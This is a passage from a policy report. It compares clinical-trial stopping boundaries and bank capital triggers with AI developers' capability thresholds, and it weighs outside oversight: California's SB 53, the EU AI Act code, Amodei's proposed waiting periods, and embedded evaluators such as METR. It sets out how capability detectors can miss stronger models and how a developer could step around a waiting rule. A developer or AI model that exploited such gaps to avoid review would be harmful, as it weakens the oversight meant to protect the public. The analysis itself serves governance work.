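In a typical trial, investigators randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a placebo and count outcomes such as deaths. If one group is clearly doing worse halfway through, they should not keep giving those patients the inferior option. They therefore schedule interim analyses, and before the first one they set a stopping boundary, the strength of evidence at which they would expect to end the trial early.

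A data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician, examines the results for each group. The sponsor, often a drug company, and the doctors treating the patients normally don't see these results, because knowing them could change how they run the trial. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides. This is a two-step trigger in which people may override the warning.

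*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, recommends that investigators state in advance who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to stop. Many AI frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision.

### Why five looks need a stricter test

Researchers conventionally call a result significant if a treatment with no effect would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). One test at the end of a trial therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. In *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much this chance rises when investigators repeat the test as the data build up. With five equally spaced tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each test in a trial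 includes the data from earlier ones.

McPherson published a short version for doctors in 1974. As Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, it showed that ten looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%, and that requiring p < 0.0107 at every look brings it back to 5%.

O'Brien and Fleming, in *A multiple testing procedure for clinical trials* (1979), proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as the data accumulate. For five looks, the trial stops at look k if

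z ≥ 2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

where z is the observed difference divided by its standard error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets this beside a method from the statistician Stuart Pocock, which requires the same z at every look. Both keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

| Share of data collected | p-value needed, O'Brien-Fleming | p-value needed, Pocock | Difference needed under O'Brien-Fleming, as a multiple of the final one |
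|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000005 | 0.016 | 5 |
| 40% | 0.0013 | 0.016 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 0.023 | 0.016 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 0.041 | 0.016 | 1 |

Early results swing widely because they rest on few patients. The O'Brien-Fleming rule therefore requires a treatment to appear five times as effective at the first look at the data as it would need to at the end. The final test is then almost as easy to pass as it would be without the earlier looks, and the trial needs few extra patients. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the protocol for a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, plans three looks and needs 560 patients instead of 546.

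A stopping boundary can't make up for late data. *Experience collecting interim data on mortality* describes RALES, a heart failure trial with a very strict early boundary. At the fourth look, in March 1998, the z statistic was 3.02, just short of the 3.04 required to cross the boundary. The data crossed it at the next look, in August, by which time investigators had recorded another 47 deaths on placebo and 28 on the drug. If they had reported every death within 24 hours, as the protocol required, the board might have recommended stopping in March.

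### Whether the boundary binds the committee

When the data in a clinical trial cross a boundary, the data monitoring committee will usually recommend stopping the trial, but "it is not obligated to do so", according to *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), still the final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Other results may complicate the decision. For example, the treatment may be working, but a new safety concern may leave the balance of benefit and risk unclear.

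The committee has less freedom to stop a trial for benefit before the data reach the boundary than to continue one after they cross it. If it stops before the boundary, the 5% guarantee no longer holds and the result may be hard to interpret. Continuing past the boundary doesn't create that problem.

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft replacement for the 2006 guidance, notes that stopping a trial for harm usually takes less proof than stopping it for benefit. A capability alarm warns of harm, so the harm boundary is the closer model. The strict early O'Brien-Fleming values protect against declaring success too soon. A developer that copied them for a danger test would be guarding mainly against false alarms, which are less serious than missed dangers.

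### The hormone trials

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested whether hormones prevented heart disease in women after menopause. One trial gave 16,608 women either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Breast cancer was the main safety concern.

Several of the trial's statisticians and officials describe the monitoring in Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*. Before fixing the boundaries, the statisticians showed the board invented results from a trial about two-thirds complete, and members said whether they would stop, continue or couldn't decide. The statisticians then wrote a rule to match those judgements. The board would consider stopping for harm only if two things happened:

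- the result for a particular disease crossed its own O'Brien-Fleming boundary;
- a global index, which counted each woman's first serious event of any listed kind, also pointed towards harm, with a z below −1.

In April 2002, the tenth interim analysis met both conditions. Invasive breast cancer had developed in 160 women taking hormones (about 37 cases per 10,000 women a year) and 116 women on placebo (about 29). The z statistic for breast cancer was −3.19, past the boundary of −2.32, and the index was −1.62. The board was not due to meet for eight weeks, so the statisticians repeated the analysis with two more months of data. The breast cancer statistic was still past its boundary, at −2.92. On May 31 the board recommended stopping the trial, and the director of the government institute sponsoring it accepted the recommendation at the meeting.

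Judgement added little to that decision, since the data had met the written rule, but it had mattered more in the preceding four years. The main test gave little weight to events soon after a woman joined, because the designers expected hormones to take three years to have their full effect on the heart and ten on cancer. In 1998 another trial found extra heart disease in the first year of treatment, and early data from the Women's Health Initiative pointed the same way. The board asked to see unweighted results as well. By early 2000 these suggested more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, although no disease had crossed its boundary. The board had the investigators warn participants that year and again in 2001, while the trial continued. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues), the board's own account, reports that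 members deliberated for several years over what to recommend.

The board added the new, unweighted test without dropping the planned one. If it had replaced the planned test when that test's assumptions about the heart proved wrong, no disease would have crossed its boundary in April 2002. On the unweighted test, the breast cancer z was only −2.05, and clots in the lung came closest to crossing, at −3.23 against a boundary of −3.25. The board also rejected proposals to redefine the outcomes it was monitoring, because the reasons for doing so came mostly from the trial's own results.

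The institute stopped a parallel trial of estrogen alone in February 2004, although no result had crossed its monitoring boundary. In late 2003 the z-score for strokes was −2.54, approaching the boundary of −2.79, and the treatment showed no benefit for the heart. The board could not agree on whether to continue, and the institute had a separate committee review the results before it stopped the trial.

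### The heart failure programme that continued

CHARM, a programme of three trials, tested the drug candesartan in 7,599 people with heart failure. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure* (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005) describes the CHARM monitoring committee's decision not to act when the results crossed a boundary. Pocock, whose method appears in the table above, was the committee's statistician.

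The committee could consider stopping for benefit if the difference in deaths across all three trials reached p < 0.0001 in the first 18 months, or p < 0.001 after that. After 18 months, the threshold for harm was p < 0.01. Under the committee's charter, stopping required both a result that crossed the threshold and proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" of a kind likely to change medical practice.

| Analysis | Deaths on candesartan | Deaths on placebo | p-value | Boundary for benefit |
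|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | 76 | 123 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| July 2000 | 133 | 198 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| March 2001 | 260 | 339 | 0.0006 | 0.001 (crossed) |
| August 2001 | 387 | 474 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |
| February 2002 | 556 | 631 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| August 2002 | 682 | 756 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Final | 886 | 945 | 0.055 | None |

In August 2001 the unrounded p-value was 0.00103, so the data were only just back inside the boundary.

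When the results crossed the threshold in March 2001, the committee voted unanimously to continue for at least six months. Only one of the three trials showed a significant difference on its own. Many reports of hospital admissions and cardiovascular deaths, the main outcome of the separate trials, had not yet been checked. Patients would take the drug for years, but the follow-up so far was short. No earlier trial had shown that drugs of this class saved lives in heart failure, and a small pilot had suggested the opposite. The members also knew that trials stopped early for benefit tend to overstate the benefit.

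In March 2001 candesartan appeared to cut the death rate by 24%, but the final estimate was 9%, with an interval from 0% to 17%. Continuing the trial also gave a clear answer on the main outcome, a 16% reduction in cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure.

The alarm was partly right, because candesartan probably reduced cardiovascular deaths, but almost all of the difference arose in the first year. After the March 2001 analysis, investigators recorded a further 626 deaths on candesartan and 606 on placebo, so patients who stayed on placebo seem to have survived almost as well, though more of them were probably hospitalized. The committee could not have known that when it voted. Its three members are also among the four authors who judge the decision right.

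CHARM is a weak precedent for cancelling a capability alarm. AstraZeneca, which made candesartan, stood to gain from early proof that the drug saved lives, so the committee's caution went against AstraZeneca's commercial interest, but an AI company that cancels an alarm acts in its own interest. The committee also received monthly safety reports and could change its mind at the next meeting, whereas a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

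### Bank capital as an alarm

American banking law gives supervisors less choice once a threshold is crossed. In 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, Congress required them to take "prompt corrective action" when a bank's capital falls too low. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the deposit insurance fund. Regulators sort banks into categories by the ratio of capital to assets.

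An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth. The restrictions tighten as its capital ratio falls. Once tangible equity is 2% of assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document that another action would work better. The rules therefore set a minimum response at each stage but leave regulators some discretion, even at the last stage.

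More than 300 insured banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the insurance fund an estimated total of almost $60 billion. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what the capital rules had achieved. Every bank that went through the rules' process for undercapitalized banks and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never entered the process.

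The GAO blamed the choice of measure. Bad loans, poor earnings and weak management usually appear before capital falls, and by the time it does, the bank may be beyond rescue. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital, and borrowers will never repay $10 million of the loans. The bank is insolvent by $2 million, but if it has written off only $2 million so far, it reports $6 million in capital, a ratio of about 6%. Its managers also have considerable influence over when it recognises the remaining losses.

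These figures cover only banks that failed, so they don't show how many others the rules pushed into raising capital in time. Regulators told the GAO that the process did encourage banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, but the warning came too late for the banks that failed.

Supervisors had better information than the capital ratios gave them. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for an average of more than a year before they failed. But the list did not require regulators to act, and in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or the capital rules applied. Those rules did require action, but they relied on the capital ratios, which revealed problems late.

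The GAO found that measures of asset quality and liquidity helped predict failure, and recommended that regulators consider extra triggers tied to unsafe practices. Regulators raised the capital ratios in 2013, but by June 2015 they had not added a trigger based on anything else. Higher ratios widen the safety margin, but the triggers still depend on when banks report their losses.

### What AI tests lack

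Random assignment lets statisticians calculate how often a trial would cross its boundary by chance alone. Nobody can calculate a capability threshold's false-alarm rate in the same way. A developer can calculate the sampling error in a benchmark score, but the false-alarm rate also depends on how closely the score corresponds to the danger. To estimate that, the developer would need models already known to be on each side of the threshold. Even in trials, the calculation accounts only for chance, not for mistaken assumptions such as the belief that hormones would take years to affect the heart.

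Trials also measure the same thing throughout. A death in 1999 counts the same as one in 2003, and each look adds data on one question about one drug. An AI developer tests a succession of different models, often with new tools, and replaces its tests when models saturate them. Results from one model don't add to the evidence about the next the way each patient's results add to the evidence about a drug. Boundaries that relax as data build up therefore can't show how a passing score should change from one model to the next.

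Bank capital has a steadier definition than AI capability, and it still failed as an early warning. Even a developer with a perfectly defined threshold could detect a crossing too late if its elicitation was weak or its testing infrequent.

An AI company also can't be kept ignorant of its own model the way a trial sponsor is kept ignorant of interim results, because its staff use the model every day. But it could let only people with no stake in the release see the model's scores on a private set of test questions. In its draft, the FDA advises that committee members have no other role in the trial and no continuing financial tie to the sponsor except their pay for the work. Sponsors usually appoint these members themselves, so this kind of independence doesn't require a regulator. Proposals for independent AI evaluators go further.

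### What developers could copy

AI companies could easily imitate the rehearsal in the hormone trials. Before testing a model, a company could show its decision-makers several invented sets of results and record which ones would make them add safeguards or pause. Had Anthropic done this, it would have known in advance how to interpret a survey in which five of 16 staff gave worrying answers.

A framework could also state the standard for overriding an alarm, as CHARM's charter did. For a danger alarm, the burden of proof should be reversed, so that the company must show strong evidence of safety to continue. If a test proves to rest on a bad assumption, the company could add a better test and keep reporting the original, as the hormone board did. It could also repeat a borderline test within a fixed number of weeks, with the response in force in the meantime if the model is in use.

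Developers could adopt banking's graduated minimum response, provided that the first steps depend on early signs. An alert well below the capability threshold might require a company to tighten security and tell a regulator, with heavier duties closer to the threshold. The watch lists are a reason for caution about Google's current arrangement, in which the company may respond to an alert by setting a new alert threshold. Several kinds of evidence should be able to start the process, including incidents and the model's behavior in ordinary use.

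Stopping boundaries can be used almost unchanged in one kind of AI evaluation, the trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with or without a model. The laboratory trial in the biology chapter needed about 430 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%. Planning three looks at the data with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries would add only about seven people per group. The chance of crossing the boundary at the first look, after 146 people in each group, would be roughly two in three if the model raised success to 20% and about 3% if it raised success to 10%. The developer would learn early of the largest effects, and a looser boundary for harm would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

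## Moving the decision outside the company

AI developers mostly judge themselves, whereas outsiders oversee drug trials and banks. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive helps decide whether to proceed with a dangerous model, and would also have to explain to investors any decision to halt.

Outsiders, rather than the developer, could run the tests, determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, or choose the response. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves all three tasks to the developer but requires it to publish its rules. The European Union's code of practice also relies on developers' own thresholds, but a regulator can overrule them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that the American government should be able to block a model before its release or even during training. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators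 work inside the companies without giving them a vote.

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who declares a crossing | Who chooses the response | What happens if outsiders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer | The state can seek a fine if the developer broke its own framework |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | The developer, using its own tiers | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and fine the company |
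| Amodei's proposed law | The developer, and an agency or testers it licenses | The government, at least when it blocks a model | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The government prevails |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, with evaluators checking | The developer | The developer | The evaluators can publish their view |

### California enforces the company's own rules

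SB 53 applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, assesses whether a model has reached them, and applies safeguards. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer decides what level of capability would make a catastrophe likely enough to matter. The framework must also describe the developer's use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the developer to let them make any decisions.

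Under SB 53, a developer may also change a threshold, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic's rewrite of its AI research threshold.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no official the power to halt a model. This rewards vague promises, because a court can tell whether a company broke a promise to pause when a model scores 65% on a named test, but could hardly ever find that it broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an overview from the American think tank AEI.

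### Europe can overrule the developer

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

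For each of these risks, the company defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of capability much like the thresholds in existing frameworks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level of the model the company is assessing. The company also writes acceptance criteria, in which it explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk meets those criteria.

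OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines no cybersecurity level above the one Astra has already reached. The code's rule about an unreached tier fills this gap, because a company following the code would have to define a higher level.

The code also requires a safety margin, which is broader than the distance between two scores because it must allow for weak elicitation, improvements to the model after the assessment, and users getting round safeguards. But the code specifies only that the margin be appropriate. In the earlier calculations for time horizons, plausible assumptions gave margins from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 17, so two companies with identical test results could both follow the code and reach opposite findings.

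The company runs the tests and normally has to bring in independent evaluators too. It can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company sends its full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due around the time of release, so the office may first see the company's reasoning when customers are about to get the model.

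Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the company to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Of the laws now in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to giving the decision to someone outside the company. But a model goes on sale unless the Commission objects, and the Commission has to find grounds for objecting quickly. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful that the Commission could stop a training run. The exemption matters most for AI research thresholds, because a model can speed up a company's own research without any customer using it.

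### Amodei's plan to let the government block a model

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause but sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the main provisions. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and government agencies or their licensed testers would also examine it. If a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its training, internal use or release.

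Under the fifth principle, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, a model that reached a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security. This is the if-then commitment of 2023 and 2024, with the government taking the company's role. It also covers training, which the EU's powers may not.

Amodei wants a defined administrative process, so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but would still give the government the power to decide, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh their own risks. A procedure can require officials to give reasons and allow companies to appeal, but officials would still have to judge what evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

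Two drafts in Congress contain parts of the plan. A House bill from June would require audits of four leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would also override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, either bill could end California's requirement to publish thresholds before a federal requirement had been shown to work. Amodei opposes this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with the view that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside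 Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted a version of one of Amodei's principles. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

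In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Earlier reviewers depended much more on what a company chose to send them. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* lists the material supplied for a previous review of an Anthropic risk report: a copy that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer who relies on such material has to know what to ask, while one who works alongside the staff may hear without asking that a test went badly, or that the company left it out of the report.

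Bank examiners have more power than METR's staff, because they work for an agency that can give a bank orders. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. If METR concludes that a model has crossed a threshold and Anthropic disagrees, METR can publish its view, but Anthropic can carry on. The watch lists of American banks had the same weakness, because nobody had to act on them.

Publication does put some pressure on developers, since METR expected its criticism of the February report to lead to a revised public version. But correcting a report is much easier than halting a model. When a finding depends on redacted evidence, as METR's October estimate of Anthropic's research speed did, outsiders also can't easily tell whether a dispute is about the facts or how to interpret them.

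### Whom experts trust to set thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
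| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include companies, governments, academics and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system has exceeded one | 1.28 |
| State bodies should verify it | 0.89 |
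| Companies should verify it | 0.79 |

The statement giving the task to companies alone had the lowest score in the survey. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest, at 1.56.

The experts were less sure about the response. They gave 0.83 to pausing when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't protect it adequately. A strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold scored exactly 0, mainly because they considered risk estimates unreliable. So the respondents supported having outsiders control detection more clearly than they supported any fixed consequence. That is close to a two-step trigger, though they weren't asked about one.

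More than half of the 379 people invited to the survey did not take part, and Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good tool. The survey took place before companies had declared any of the threshold crossings in this report's cases. Even then, private-sector respondents were less keen to involve a regulator. They gave a score of 0.5 to notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while other respondents gave it 1.33.

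### Why an outsider might decide better

Commercial pressure is the main reason to move the decision. In the earlier example, a company that bore only a third of the harm would lose 10 units from a long halt, more than it would lose by releasing a model it knew had crossed the threshold. An outside decider who counted the full harm of 20 units would halt once the probability of a crossing passed 50%.

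The outsider may also be able to reduce the loss from a halt. Suppose 7 of the 10 units are business that the company would lose to rivals during the halt. If a regulator halts every company with a similar model, most of that loss disappears and about 3 units remain. The halt is then worthwhile for society above a probability of 15%, and for the company above 45%. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. A common halt is one of the few responses that reduce both the incentive and the risk.

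A single outside body could also apply the same threshold to every company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google word their thresholds for AI research differently, so a model that crosses one might not cross another. A regulator that saw every company's results would also learn which tests had saturated and how often an alarm was justified, which no single developer has enough models to find out.

But a national regulator can't stop developers in other countries, so a long halt in one country could let them take the lead. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slower progress, and therefore an international agreement.

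### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Companies know their models best, and people who can test a frontier model properly are scarce enough that the EU code includes an exemption for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. But METR, an outside evaluator, caught the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey. A company's expertise is a good reason to let it help with elicitation, but a weaker reason to let it interpret the result.

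The slowness of an outside agency is harder to deal with. Even Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree-creature. If an agency takes 60 days to decide, models' time horizons grow by about 46% over that period at METR's latest rate. The effect of the delay depends on whether the company may proceed while it waits. If it may, delay favours release and the agency can only comment; otherwise, the agency can cause a halt by doing nothing. A fixed rule could impose a short hold after an alarm and give the agency a deadline for extending it, so that neither side gains much from delay.

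An outside decision-maker also needs to see unreleased test questions, methods that would help a competitor, and sometimes details that would help an attacker. Each additional person with access to this confidential material adds to the risk of a leak. Regulators in other industries routinely handle such material, and an agency could publish its finding while withholding the evidence. The public would then have to trust the agency much as it now has to trust METR.

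### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or a few companies in it, shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this accusation.

Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, publishes risk reports and observes a short waiting period, so a law requiring all three would mean less change for Anthropic than for a rival that had none of them. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay was published, according to Parekh, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

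On the other hand, the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Regulation usually protects large companies by burdening small ones, and this plan would leave most small companies alone. It would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. The rule's details would be a better guide to whom it favors than Amodei's motives. If the waiting period covers models much stronger than any model yet cleared for any company, it slows the leader and lets others catch up. If it covers models much stronger than a company's own last one, every company waits and the leader keeps its lead. A rule written to protect the leader would probably take the second form, but so would an honest rule meant to slow every company.

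Capture by politicians is at least as serious a danger as capture by Anthropic. A government that wants a model for its armed forces, or dislikes a company's chief executive, also has a conflict of interest. A detector fixed in advance helps most here, because an official who must act on a published test result has less room to punish or favor particular companies than one who must decide whether a risk is "unacceptable".

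### A fixed wait as a trigger

Amodei's fourth principle needs much less judgement, because it applies to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using such a model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The company may still use the model for safety and security work.

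In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of a waiting period. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The effect is small because researchers keep using the last AI model that completed its wait. If the best model has a time horizon of 27 hours, one that is 60 days behind the trend has a horizon of about 18 hours and is still very useful.

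An earlier proposal, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would let companies use AI for AI research only if it was trained at least nine months earlier. At the same rate of progress, researchers would be limited to AI with a time horizon of about five hours. The rule would require a reliable record of training dates, but no capability detector.

### When the detector misjudges "much stronger"

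Suppose a law required a model to wait if its measured time horizon was at least 1.5 times that of the last model to complete a wait. Suppose also that each measurement had a 95% interval of a factor of two in either direction, which is more precise than METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If the errors were independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the rule would miss 28% of models whose true horizon had doubled and delay 21% of models that had not improved at all. Testing both models on the same tasks would reduce these rates because some of the errors would cancel out.

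False alarms do little damage here, though these error rates would be terrible for a trigger that halted training. A company that has to wait for a model no better than its last one can keep using the last one, and loses only what the new model would have saved in speed or cost. After a miss, the company could use a much stronger model to develop its successor before anyone had properly tested the stronger model. Lifland's estimate of two months assumes that every incremental improvement has to wait. If 28% of them escaped and the delay shrank in proportion, it would fall to about six weeks. Because misses do more harm than false alarms, it makes sense to set the cutoff low, or to make every new frontier model wait unless the developer can show that it is no stronger than the last one.

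The choice of which earlier model to compare against matters as much as the cutoff. If the law compared each model with the one before, a company could release a model every seven or eight weeks, each with a horizon 40% longer than the last, and never have to wait, even though horizons would grow tenfold in a year. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so a second 40% step brings the total increase to 96% and triggers the rule. The clock starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor. A developer that wrongly claims a model is exempt pays a penalty, and the auditor can end a wait early in an emergency.

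Thresholds could also use measures other than time horizons. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is precise and hard to dispute, but it does not capture the effects of the later reinforcement learning stage. A company could make a model much better at research through that stage alone without triggering a detector based on loss.

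People also disagree about when the wait should begin. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start it only once the public has the model. Patel argues that a company that can't safely release a model certainly shouldn't use it to build the next one. Under that rule, Anthropic could never use its unreleased Model 2 for this research. But the rule would also give companies a strong reason to release models they would otherwise have held back.

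Lifland would rather limit the share of computing power that companies devote to making models more capable, which avoids having to measure capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Outsiders would check the company's records of how its chips were used. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. Somebody would still have to decide which research counts as making models more capable.

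A waiting period on its own is an automatic rule with a mild response. When it ends, the company may use the model whatever the tests have found, unless someone can extend the wait. Amodei's plan gives an agency that power. Like the reviewers in the earlier example, the agency could add a pause but not cancel one. Those reviewers improved on the automatic rule as long as they had their own evidence. The agency would have 60 to 90 days to gather such evidence, and embedded evaluators could start collecting it before that period began.
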